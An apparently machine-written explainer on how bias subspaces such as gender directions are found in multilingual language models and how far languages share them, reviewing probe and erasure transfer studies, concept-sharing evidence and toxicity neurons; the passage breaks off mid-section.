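# Why multilingual language models share bias subspaces across languages

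## What a bias subspace is and how it is found

A multilingual language model is a neural network that learns from text in many languages at once, using one set of parameters for all of them. It represents every piece of text as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Social attributes such as gender vary along particular directions among these vectors, and a bias subspace is the small set of directions that together encode one such attribute. Researchers can use it to measure stereotyped associations, such as how far "nurse" lies towards the female side. The directions for different languages partly coincide, and why they do is an open question. If languages share the subspace, engineers might be able to remove a bias from many languages by working in one.

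### From text to vectors

A multilingual model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, using a single vocabulary shared by all languages. A look-up table gives each token a starting vector, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Multilingual BERT, a 110-million-parameter model used in much of the early work, has twelve layers, and larger models have several dozen. In each layer, an attention step adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, so the vector for "nurse" in "he is a nurse" comes to include information from "he". A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vectors into probabilities for the next word or a missing word.

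Researchers can copy the vectors from any layer. They often average a text's token vectors to get one vector for the whole text, as Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) did with the last layer of multilingual BERT in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*.

A language mean is the average of the vectors for a large sample of text in one language, such as French. These means differ between languages, so part of each vector encodes which language the text was in. In *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) plotted vectors from the multilingual model Aya-expanse for 100 sentences, each in English, French, German and Dutch. Although the sentences were translations of one another, the points fell into four clusters, one per language. Two-dimensional plots can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, but the clustering itself is not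 in much doubt. Subtracting each language's mean from its vectors removes the constant part that encodes the language, which makes positions in two languages easier to compare.

### The axis and the positions on it

An attribute lies along a direction when changing that attribute, and nothing else in the text, moves the vector by roughly the same displacement every time. If the step from "he is a doctor" to "she is a doctor" is about the same as the step from "the boy slept" to "the girl slept", gender has a direction. Call the vector of length one in that direction g. This is the attribute axis. The stereotype position of a word w is then the inner product of its vector x(w) with g:

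s(w) = x(w) · g

that is, multiply the two lists number by number and add up. Let g point from male to female. "Woman" should then have a high score, because being female is part of its meaning. "Nurse" has no gender in its English definition, so a score well away from zero is a stereotype. An early example comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), which ranked occupations along the line from "he" to "she" in English word vectors built from news text. "Nurse" came second at the female end, after "homemaker". "Maestro" and "skipper" led the male end.

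Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that vectors had only two numbers and that we had already subtracted the language means. These figures are invented:

| Word | English | Language B | Language C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| woman | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| man | (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| nurse | (1.5, 3) | (0.2, 3) | (3, 1.5) |

The step from "man" to "woman" is (4, 0) in both English and B, so the two languages share the same axis, g = (1, 0). However, "nurse" sits at 1.5 on that axis in English and at 0.2, close to neutral, in B. In language C, the axis is (0, 1), at right angles to the English one, but "nurse" sits at 1.5 on it, as in English.

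Languages can share an axis without sharing a bias, so the two need separate explanations. We found g using only "man" and "woman", which doesn't determine where "nurse" will fall on it. A model could represent "female" the same way in all its languages and still learn its associations with nursing separately from each language's text.

### Finding the subspace

Vectors from real models are noisy, so no single pair of words gives a reliable estimate of g. Three families of methods estimate it, and they produce subspaces with very different numbers of dimensions.

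In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) describe a method called SentenceDebias. They start with pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", that differ only in gender. They collect sentences containing one word of a pair from Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit threads and speech transcripts, and copy each sentence with the other word swapped in. They run both versions through the model to get sentence vectors, then use principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors vary most. The first few of these directions span the bias subspace. To debias a new sentence, they subtract the part of its vector that lies in that subspace.

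The result depends on which mean is subtracted before the analysis. The older procedure for word vectors, which *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (2022) describes, subtracts from each word the mean of its own pair. This removes what the two words share and leaves half the difference between them. The equation Liang and colleagues print instead subtracts the mean of all male sentences from each male sentence and the mean of all female sentences from each female sentence. Read literally, this removes the average gender difference and keeps the topics, so the pairwise version is the one to have in mind.

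The weak point of any method based on word pairs is that somebody has to choose the pairs. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed ten directions based on hand-picked pairs from English word vectors and found that a linear classifier could still tell masculine-leaning from feminine-leaning words 80.7% of the time. After they removed ten directions learned from labelled data, accuracy fell to 54.4%.

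Their way of learning the directions is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It needs vectors with gender labels and goes as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender. Its weights form a vector w, which we scale to length one.
2. Replace every x by x − (x · w)w, which flattens the data along w and makes that classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the flattened data, and repeat until no classifier beats always guessing the commoner label.

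The collected w's are at right angles to one another and span the gender subspace. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors, which reduced accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. They used 300 classifiers for biographies encoded by BERT, while Gonen and colleagues used 100 per language.

The third family skips classifiers. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, compute the cross-covariance between vectors and labels, a matrix that records how strongly each coordinate of x rises and falls with the label z. A singular value decomposition sorts the directions in that matrix by strength, and the method, SAL, drops the strongest. For a two-valued attribute the matrix is very simple. Let z be 1 for female and 0 for male, let p be the share of female texts, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average female and male vectors. Then

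cov(x, z) = E[xz] − E[x]E[z] = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is one vector, the difference between the two class means, up to a scale factor. There is only one direction to remove.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that removing the cross-covariance direction is enough to stop any linear probe from beating a constant guess. The average score that a linear probe gives a class equals its score at the class mean. If the two class means coincide, the probe gives both classes the same average score, and by Jensen's inequality it can do no better than a constant guess under any convex loss. Conversely, if no linear probe beats a constant guess, the means must be equal. The LEACE method removes the direction with the smallest possible average change to the vectors. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the direction, and undoes the rescaling. This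 did less damage than SAL in the paper's experiments, where erasing part of speech at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, attribute INLP's use of a hundred directions to its classifier. The usual choice, a support vector machine, draws its boundary to leave the widest gap between the classes, so w depends almost entirely on the points near the boundary and does not follow the line between the class means. Projecting out w closes only part of the distance between the means, the next classifier finds some of what is left, and so on. On the word vectors where INLP needed 10 to 15 projections, a single projection along the difference of means was enough. INLP also removes more dimensions when there are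 more than two labels. For 18 parts of speech, it removed 360 dimensions from BERT's vectors, while LEACE removed 17.

Many of the dozens to hundreds of gender directions that Ravfogel and colleagues reported are therefore products of the INLP procedure, so comparing the INLP subspaces of two languages means comparing a few strong directions and many doubtful ones. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also found that some of INLP's apparent side benefits, such as better agreement with human judgements of word similarity, appear just as well after random extra projections.

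Shao and colleagues' own test on word vectors seems to conflict with the one-direction argument. Removing one direction left a linear classifier as accurate as before, and removing a second reduced its accuracy to 50.2%. This is probably because neither the vectors nor the labels were centred to have mean zero. Without centring, if the label has one column per gender, the columns of the matrix are multiples of the two class means, which span two directions.

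The guarantee covers only linear probes. After INLP, a small neural network still recovered gender from the word vectors with 85.0% accuracy. The guarantee also concerns average loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still carry information about how to rank individual texts. Finally, it holds only for the dataset as a whole, so male and female means can be equal across all biographies but differ among nurses, or be equal across pooled text in five languages but differ within each language.

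### Tests of sharing

Once we have an axis or a subspace for each of two languages, we can test whether the languages share it in three ways. In probe transfer, we train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the vectors, in language A and test it unchanged in language B. In erasure transfer, we fit an erasure in A, apply it to vectors from B, and check whether a new probe trained in B can still predict the attribute. In causal transfer, we change one internal component, for instance by setting a neuron (one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer) to zero, and check whether biased output changes in the same way in both languages.

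These tests can disagree. For example, suppose the difference between the female and male means is (2, 1, 0) in A and (2, 0, 1) in B. A probe that weights the coordinates by A's difference transfers well, since it separates the genders by 5 in A and by 4 in B. But erasing A's direction from B's vectors only shrinks B's difference to (0.4, −0.8, 1), which is three fifths of its original length, and a new probe in B will find it unless the data are very noisy. A probe can therefore transfer when the two directions overlap only partly, while erasure needs them to overlap almost completely. Gonen and colleagues found this pattern in multilingual BERT, where gender probes transferred easily between English, French and Spanish but INLP erasures hardly transferred at all.

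Conversely, a probe can fail to transfer even when erasure transfers perfectly. If the difference is (2, 1, 0) in both languages but the mean of language B lies ten units further along that direction, a probe with its cut-off set in A will label every text in B female. This is one reason to subtract the language means first.

Success on both tests would not establish causal transfer, because a model can encode information at a layer without using it there. *LEACE* found that erasing part-of-speech information from a single layer of BERT did the most damage at layer 11, whereas previous work had found that probes read part of speech best from earlier layers. A probe that works equally well in ten languages is therefore weak evidence that the model's biased answers in those languages have a shared source.

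### How bias is scored

Causal tests need a measure of biased output. CrowS-Pairs consists of paired sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, such as "Greg was a successful marijuana entrepreneur" and the same sentence about Cynthia. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so an unbiased model scores 50%. Translation can change what a pair tests. In the four-language version that Peng and colleagues use, the German translation of that pair omits marijuana, so it tests a stereotype about entrepreneurs in general. The samples are also small. Peng and colleagues calculate that with 40 pairs, a score must exceed 62.5% to count as significant bias.

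BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question-answering, presents a short scene with two people and asks which of them did something. In the ambiguous version the scene does not settle the matter and the right answer is "unknown"; in the disambiguated version an added sentence settles it, half the time against the stereotype. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *MBBQ*, extended part of it to Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. They score the two versions separately:

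- Ambiguous: (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) ÷ number of ambiguous questions.
- Disambiguated: (correct answers where the facts fit the stereotype − correct answers where they contradict it) ÷ number of disambiguated questions.

A model that answers 100 ambiguous questions with 30 stereotyped choices, 20 counter-stereotyped ones and 50 "unknowns" scores 0.10. Native speakers checked that each stereotype exists in all four languages. A control set replaces the two people with first names of the same gender, because a model that reads Turkish badly will make mistakes unrelated to prejudice. Even with these checks, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that most of the 2024-era models they could score were significantly more biased in some languages than in others, usually scoring highest in Spanish. SHADES covers more languages, with stereotypes that speakers of 16 languages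 contributed and translated.

The true-positive-rate gap measures bias in a task, such as predicting people's professions from their biographies. If a classifier trained for this task recognises 90% of female nurses as nurses but 70% of male ones, the gap for nursing is 20 percentage points. The root mean square of the gaps over all professions gives one figure per model. Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, report gaps for multilingual BERT of 15.4 points in English, 22.8 in French and 27.6 in German before any debiasing.

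By the same measure, erasing an axis can leave much of a bias in place. In *LEACE*, erasure cut the gap on English biographies from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised it to 0.158. No linear probe could predict gender from those vectors across the whole dataset, but the male and female means may well have still differed within a single profession, which would be enough for a new classifier to treat the two groups differently. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem, so in their biography experiments they trained each INLP classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

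## How much of the gender subspace languages share

Gonen and colleagues made the first detailed measurement of this sharing in 2022, using multilingual BERT, a model from 2018. They used short third-person biographies from the web. The collection scripts match a name followed by a phrase such as "is a nurse" and label the person's gender from names and pronouns. After dropping rare professions, the team had 255,682 biographies in English, 46,931 in Spanish and 42,773 in French. They left out German because there were too few biographies. The three sets are not translations of one another, so similarity between two languages' gender directions can't come from the same sentences appearing in both.

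The labels record the gender of a particular person, which is usually clear from the text. The study therefore measures the attribute axis, but not where "nurse" falls on it in each language.

### Probes and erasures across languages

For each language, Gonen and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the biographies' vectors and ran it unchanged on the other two languages. They then fitted INLP in each language for 100 rounds, removed the resulting 100 directions (out of 768) from the vectors of all three languages, and measured how well logistic regression could still predict gender. The accuracies, in percent, were:

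| Biographies in | Always guessing "male" | English probe | French probe | Spanish probe | After English erasure | After French erasure | After Spanish erasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 53.7 | 99.3 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 53.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| French | 71.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.1 | 71.4 | 94.9 |
| Spanish | 72.6 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 72.5 |

A gender probe trained on French is almost as accurate on English as one trained on English. But removing everything INLP found in French leaves gender almost fully readable in English, while removing what it found in English reduces accuracy on English to chance.

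Erasure transfers weakly across languages, so the paper's description of the effect as virtually nil is a little too strong. Men make up more than 70% of the French and Spanish biographies, so a probe can improve less on always guessing "male". The English erasure removes about a tenth of the probe's gain over that guess in French (2.7 of 26.3 points) and over a fifth in Spanish (2.9 of 13.1). In English, the probe is almost always right, so a small drop in accuracy can mean a large relative increase in errors. The French erasure more than triples the English error rate, from 0.7% to 2.4%.

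The team also measured how erasure affected profession prediction. Within a language, performance dropped by 1.8 points in English, 4.8 in French and 6.0 in Spanish, but across languages it never dropped by more than 0.7. Removing a hundred directions is therefore fairly harmless in itself. The larger drops within a language probably occur because profession and gender are correlated in the data, so removing gender information also removes some information about profession.

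### Overlap between the subspaces

To see why the two tests disagree, Gonen and colleagues compared the subspaces directly. For English and French the procedure was:

1. Project the English vectors onto the English gender subspace, keeping only the part INLP had marked as gendered.
2. Remove the French gender subspace from what is left.
3. Measure how much variance survives, adding it up over the principal components.

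Removing the French subspace would leave no variance if the two subspaces were identical, and all of it if they were at right angles. But two unrelated subspaces of this size also overlap by chance, since 100 random directions in a 768-dimensional space capture on average 100/768, or 13%, of any vector's squared length. The team therefore repeated step 2 with a random subspace of the same size in place of the French one. Removing the French subspace eliminated more variance than removing the random one, but still left a good deal. The other two language pairs showed the same pattern.

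This shows that the subspaces partly overlap, though the overlap may not all be gender. The test measures variance of any kind, and a direction that helps a classifier tell men from women can also carry information about jobs or writing style. The English gender subspace held far more variance than a random subspace of the same size. Gonen and colleagues suggest that this is because gender is prominent in text about people, but other information in those directions would have the same effect.

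The cosines between individual directions are more informative. A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. Among the 10,000 pairings of an English direction with a French one, the three highest cosines were between the first direction in each language (0.777), the second in each (0.597) and the third in each (0.453). The mean absolute cosine over all pairings was 0.037.

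That mean is close to what chance would give. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a paper about search models, derives a standard deviation of 1/√768 = 0.0361 for the cosine of two random directions in 768 dimensions. The mean absolute value of a bell curve centered on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation, which gives 0.029 here. The observed 0.037 is slightly higher. The three matched pairs explain almost none of the difference, because they add less than 0.0002 to a mean over 10,000 pairs. A more likely reason is that BERT's vectors don't use all their dimensions equally. Random directions in about 465 dimensions would have a mean absolute cosine of 0.037. But a cosine of 0.453 is more than twelve standard deviations from zero.

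English and French share a few leading directions, and the rest look nearly unrelated. Similarly, the first two or three INLP classifiers predict gender about as well in another language as in their own, but later ones do not.

### One gender direction per language may be enough

Gonen and colleagues conclude that each language has a few dominant gender directions, which it shares with the others, and many weaker ones of its own. One good shared direction is enough for a probe to transfer. Erasure would transfer fully only if every direction were shared, because a new probe can use any that remain.

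This account fits the results, but so would a single gender direction per language, if the directions overlapped only partly. Suppose two languages have two-dimensional vectors. In language A, the female mean is (1, 0) and the male mean is (−1, 0). In language B, the corresponding means are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6). Individual texts scatter around their means with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each axis. Each language has exactly one gender direction, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.8, close to the 0.777 for English and French.

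A's probe checks whether the first number is positive. In B the means are 0.8 from zero on that axis, or four standard deviations, so A's probe mislabels about three texts in 100,000. Erasing the first axis moves both of A's means to (0, 0), and no linear probe can then do better than guess. B's means move to (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6), which are still three standard deviations from zero, so a new probe reading the second number mislabels about one text in 740. A's probe therefore works nearly perfectly on B, but erasing A's gender direction does almost nothing to stop a new probe from detecting gender in B, even though neither language has a set of language-specific gender directions.

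If the cosine between two languages' gender directions is c, a probe from one language keeps a fraction c of the separation in the other, while erasing the first language's direction leaves a fraction √(1 − c²). At a cosine of 0.9, erasure still leaves 44% of the separation, and reducing that to 10% requires a cosine of 0.995, so failed erasure is weak evidence against sharing.

It is doubtful that all the later directions are really language-specific, since INLP finds far more directions than a two-valued attribute needs. Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who list the multilingual BERT study among the users of INLP, recommend a single projection along the difference of means for such work. INLP's later directions could differ between two languages with the same underlying geometry, and might even differ between two halves of the English data, because the texts nearest a classifier's boundary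 depend partly on chance in the sample. Gonen and colleagues compare English with French but don't compare two samples of English, so we don't know what cosine a perfect match would have produced.

The simple geometry doesn't fit the actual figures exactly, though. If the male and female biographies formed two equal bell curves, an accuracy of 99.3% would put each mean about 2.46 standard deviations from the boundary. Erasing a direction at a cosine of 0.777 would leave 63% of that distance, and accuracy would fall to about 94%. It fell only to 97.6% after the French erasure, which removed that direction and 99 others. Extra gender directions in English would make up for part of the loss, as the authors suppose, and so would uneven noise. If the scatter on the second axis of the example were 0.1 rather than 0.2, the gap available to the new probe in B would be six standard deviations instead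 of three.

I think the study is good evidence that the languages share one gender axis strongly but imperfectly, and perhaps a second and third, but poor evidence for dozens of language-specific axes.

### An English direction applied to Chinese

In *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, Liang, Dufter and Schütze (2020) tried erasure on a more distant pair of languages, English and Chinese. They took a gender direction from English text, removed it inside multilingual BERT while the model processed Chinese, and looked at which pronouns it predicted.

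Their method, DensRay, starts from 46 English family words such as "father" and "sister", in sentences from Wikipedia. For every pair of occurrences it takes the difference d between the two vectors. It then looks for the direction q that makes (q · d)² large for pairs of opposite gender and small for pairs of the same gender:

maximise Σ(opposite gender) (q · d)² − Σ(same gender) (q · d)²

This has a simple solution when there are equal numbers of male and female occurrences and the weights are equal, as in the team's setup. The average of (q · d)² over opposite-gender pairs is the spread of the male vectors along q, plus the spread of the female vectors, plus (q · δ)², where δ is the difference between the two means. The average over same-gender pairs is just the sum of the two spreads. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves (q · δ)², which is largest when q points along δ.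 With these settings, DensRay is therefore the difference of means again, so this experiment avoids the problems of INLP's hundred directions.

The team computed one direction for each layer and removed it at every layer in turn. For the test they hid the pronoun in sentences of the form "he is a professor", using 320 occupations in English and 302 in Chinese translation, and took the gap between the log probabilities of "he" and "she", always subtracting the smaller from the larger. The average gaps were:

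| Model and test language | Before | After removing the English direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multilingual BERT, Chinese | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| Multilingual BERT, English | 1.66 | 1.33 |
| English-only BERT, English | 1.98 | 0.36 |

In Chinese, the favoured pronoun went from about 4.0 times as likely as the other to about 3.4 times. Liang, Dufter and Schütze call this effective debiasing, which seems generous for a 12% reduction. But the same direction, which came from English, reduced the gap by only 20% in English itself, so the Chinese effect is more than half as large as the best that could be expected. The main limitation is the method's weak performance on multilingual BERT in any language.

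The edit also made the model less likely to predict either Chinese pronoun, with their combined probability falling from 0.31 to 0.17. The comparison includes no random direction, so we don't know how much effect any edit of this size would have. The score also ignores which pronoun is more likely, so it doesn't show whether the occupations that lean female in English also lean female in Chinese.

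The result is compatible with the failed erasures in French and Spanish because the two studies measure different things. A new probe can learn to use whatever gender information remains after an erasure, but the model's own output layer does not change. In the two-number example, a fixed layer that scores texts in B along (0.8, 0.6) puts the means at plus and minus 1 before the first axis is erased and at plus and minus 0.36 afterward. A new probe trained after the erasure would put them at plus and minus 0.6. An erasure can therefore reduce biased output more than it reduces the gender information a probe can recover.

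### Newer models, other languages and other attributes

No one appears to have published the full set of gender tests (probes, erasures and cosines) on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Shao and colleagues applied an INLP erasure fitted in English to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The German and French gaps in profession prediction hardly changed, but neither did the English gap, so the result is weak evidence about whether the languages share a subspace. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) edits a model using prompts in Czech, German or Russian and tests it in another of the three. German prompts reduced stereotyped output most in both German and Czech, while prompts in the test language worked better on the paper's measure of bias in the model's representation. These results are roughly what one would expect if languages share part of an axis.

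The best geometric evidence from a recent model concerns its assistant persona, not social groups. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied Qwen3-32B, a model from 2025. For each of 31 languages, they calculated the difference between the model's average vectors when it answers as its usual assistant persona and when it plays another character. Cosines with the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743.

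Unlike the BERT study, this one shows how high the cosine could be given the noise. Two independent English runs agreed at 0.969 and two Swahili runs at 0.886, so noise alone would reduce a perfect match between the two languages to about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93. The Swahili direction differs from the English one by more than noise can explain. The cosines averaged 0.846 for languages with a lot of text on the web and 0.577 for those with little. If gender behaved the same way, erasing the English axis would leave about 41% of the separation in Spanish and 93% in Swahili. But gender may behave differently. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the direction for refusing harmful requests was nearly parallel across 14 languages.

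There is little evidence on gender itself from languages outside Europe, though the Chinese experiment provides some. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) reports that a multilingual sentence encoder has almost equally strong gender associations in Hindi and English (effect sizes of 0.93 and 0.94), but it measures each language separately, so it doesn't test for a shared axis.

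Schröter and Basirat (2025), in *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested transfer among five European languages, Arabic, and Beja, a Cushitic language absent from multilingual BERT's training data. They trained probes to predict a noun's grammatical gender in one language and measured how much the probes reduced uncertainty in another. Transfer was good between languages with similar gender categories, and family relationship mattered less. However, the model is again multilingual BERT, and the probes predict the grammatical gender of nouns such as "door", not the gender of people. The scoring also sets negative values to zero, which hides cases where a probe trained on another language did worse than no probe. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, estimated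 grammatical gender directions separately for Spanish and French. The difference of means did better than a support vector machine, which is another reason to recompute the gender cosines using the difference of means.

Several studies cover attributes other than gender in more than one language, but they don't measure how closely the languages' directions match. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) covers six social categories, including age, disability and sexual orientation, in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, and uses fairly recent models such as Qwen3-8B. Its probes separate stereotyped from correct answers, with a score for each category in each language. These scores show that the information is present in all four languages, but not that it lies along the same direction. *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem,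 Seth and colleagues, 2026) rotates each language's vectors towards the English ones before steering a model's political leanings, on the grounds that ideological directions don't line up by themselves. That may well be right, but we can't tell from successful steering after a rotation how far apart the directions were.

Tests of probe transfer for religion or ethnicity are hard to find, if there are any. They would also need more than a single cosine, because with five religious groups, the differences between the group means can span four dimensions. Two languages might share the direction that separates Christians from Muslims but not the one that separates Hindus from Buddhists. Even gender has mostly been treated as binary. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts 72 studies (68%) that represent only men and women, and 18 that include non-binary people.

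## First explanation: the model stores concepts once for all languages

If English and French partly share a gender axis, the simplest explanation would be that the model stores each concept once and uses it for every language. On this view, the early layers turn words of any language into vectors that encode meaning, the middle layers process those vectors, and the late layers turn the result into words of the output language. The middle layers form a shared concept space, so a direction for "female" there would serve both French and English.

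Written as a sum, the middle-layer vector of a word w in language L is

x_L(w) = m_L + c(w) + r_L(w)

where m_L is the language mean, c(w) is the part of the meaning common to all languages, and r_L(w) is whatever is peculiar to that word in that language. In the step from "man" to "woman", the language mean cancels out. What remains is c(woman) − c(man), which is the same in every language, plus a difference between two r terms. If the r terms are small, all languages have nearly the same gender axis. There is good evidence that something like c exists and that models use it, but much less that r is small.

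### How close translations lie

In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) compared 88 languages in XLM-R, a later relative of multilingual BERT. For each language, they computed the mean of its vectors and the directions along which the vectors vary most, typically 335 out of 768. They then projected one language's vectors onto another language's subspace and measured how much worse the model became at predicting hidden words. Predictions were much worse when the subspace kept its own mean, but only moderately worse in the middle layers when they shifted it to the mean of the language being tested. By a separate distance measure, the centred subspaces of two languages in layers 6 to 11 differed on average by no more than a five-degree rotation would produce.

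A gender axis turned by five degrees has a cosine of 0.996 with the original, and erasing either axis would leave only 9% of the separation along the other. Yet the leading English and French gender directions in multilingual BERT have a cosine of 0.777, or an angle of 39 degrees. The discrepancy may arise because the models differ and the INLP directions are noisy. But both results could also be right, because Chang and colleagues compared the overall spread of the vectors, not the meaning of particular directions. Suppose the vectors of languages A and B spread equally along the same two directions, but gender lies along one in A and the other in B. The two subspaces then coincide exactly, even though the gender axes are at right angles.

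A more direct test is to check whether sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, ran 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences through four models and measured the cosine similarity of each pair's vectors at every layer. They subtracted the average for mismatched pairs, since vectors in these models tend to be similar whatever the text. Translations had more similar vectors than mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for two English-dominated models (Llama 2 and Llama 3), the Chinese-dominated Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, whose training data has no dominant language.

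### Moving a concept between languages

Closeness could be a by-product that the model never uses. To find out, researchers copy a vector from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes, a technique called activation patching. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied it to word translation in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. One prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and another asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. The team copied the vector at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

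- At layers 0 to 11 the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese.
- At layers 12 to 16 it answered "lemon" in Italian.
- From about layer 16 on it answered "book" in Italian.

The output language and the concept reach the last position at different layers, so an experimenter can change one without changing the other. In a further test, the team patched the vectors at the word to be translated, and the model produced "book" in Chinese, which was not the correct answer to either prompt.

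This could still happen if the model stored a separate concept of "book" for each language and could translate between every pair. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors for one concept over prompts in five input languages and patched in the average. If the languages had unrelated vectors for "book", the average would be meaningless. Instead, it made the correct Chinese word more probable than a vector from a single source language did. The same happened in six other models, including Llama 2 70B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

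One of the five input languages was Chinese, so the average contained a trace of the answer. In a companion experiment that avoids this problem, the model wrote English definitions from averages that included no English, and the definitions were about as good as those it wrote when given the English word.

However, averaging can help even when the languages share only part of a concept. If five languages each have a vector of length one, and every pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.6, their average has a cosine of √((1 + 4 × 0.6)/5) = 0.82 with each of them. If a sixth language's vector also has a cosine of 0.6 with each of the five, its cosine with the average is 0.6/0.82 = 0.73, which is higher than its cosine with any single one. The experiment rules out fully separate concepts, but it is consistent with sizeable r terms. It also used simple concepts, many of them things one could draw.

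Steering experiments come closer to testing an attribute axis. Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama 3's middle-layer vectors for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model continued 1,000 Spanish texts and 1,000 Chinese product reviews. The English difference shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as effectively as the difference between the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words, usually with little loss of fluency. A direction fitted in English therefore had a causal effect in Spanish and Chinese, though it encodes approval rather than a social group.

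### Shared features and the order of the layers

In 2025 Anthropic looked for the individual components behind such effects in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and traced which sparse features led to the answer. In all three languages, the same core features for smallness and for opposites activated a feature for largeness, which later layers turned into a word in the right language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. But even in the multilingual part of the circuit, only 20 of the 27 features were active for all three prompts, and only 10 had an important influence on the answer in all three, according to Anthropic's technical account.

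*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) measured the overlap in active features on 300 sentences in Gemma-3-27B, a 2025 model, by dividing the number of features active for both texts by the number active for either. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which share neither script nor wording, scored 0.39 averaged over all layers and 0.57 at the peak, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. An English sentence and its English paraphrase scored 0.63. But features that responded to a given meaning in both English and Russian failed to respond to Serbian sentences with that meaning up to four times as often as to English rewordings. Some of that gap arises because the features were chosen for their response to English and Russian. Even so, the languages with the most training text may share a concept that is only partly available to the rest.

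The placement of the features fits the three stages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) found that in Llama 3.2 1B, features shared by nine or more of 15 languages cluster in the early and middle layers, while features specific to one language cluster in the middle and late layers.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, mapped the stages causally in three newer models. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to English. They then copied the vector at the last position of the successful prompt into the failing run. As a control, they copied in a vector from a different sentence, which could carry the output language but not the content. The layers at which each kind of information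 began to transfer were:

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related target languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

At layer 17 of Gemma, the vector from the matching sentence improved the failing translation by 1.8 points on a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, while the vector from a different sentence made it 2.4 points worse. The effect was much larger in a reading test with four answer options, where accuracy with the matching vector rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. But the answers in that test are single letters, so the vector may have carried little more than the answer letter.

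Qian and Scherrer find that the model settles on a non-English output language after the content, whereas Dumas and colleagues found that the language came first. The difference may be due to measurement, since Dumas and colleagues looked only at the first token of the answer, while Qian and Scherrer identified the language of whole generated sentences. As the model generates a sentence, it can draw again on the unedited parts of the prompt. Both studies also show only when information reaches the last position, and an earlier position may have held it several layers before.

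### Toxicity: a mechanism in 36 neurons

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) traced the shared mechanism for one harmful trait, toxicity, to individual neurons. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, they asked why training a model in English to avoid toxic text also makes it less toxic in other languages. They worked mainly with mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters.

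Their explanation starts from the feed-forward layer. Leaving out some constants, its output for an input vector x is a sum over its neurons:

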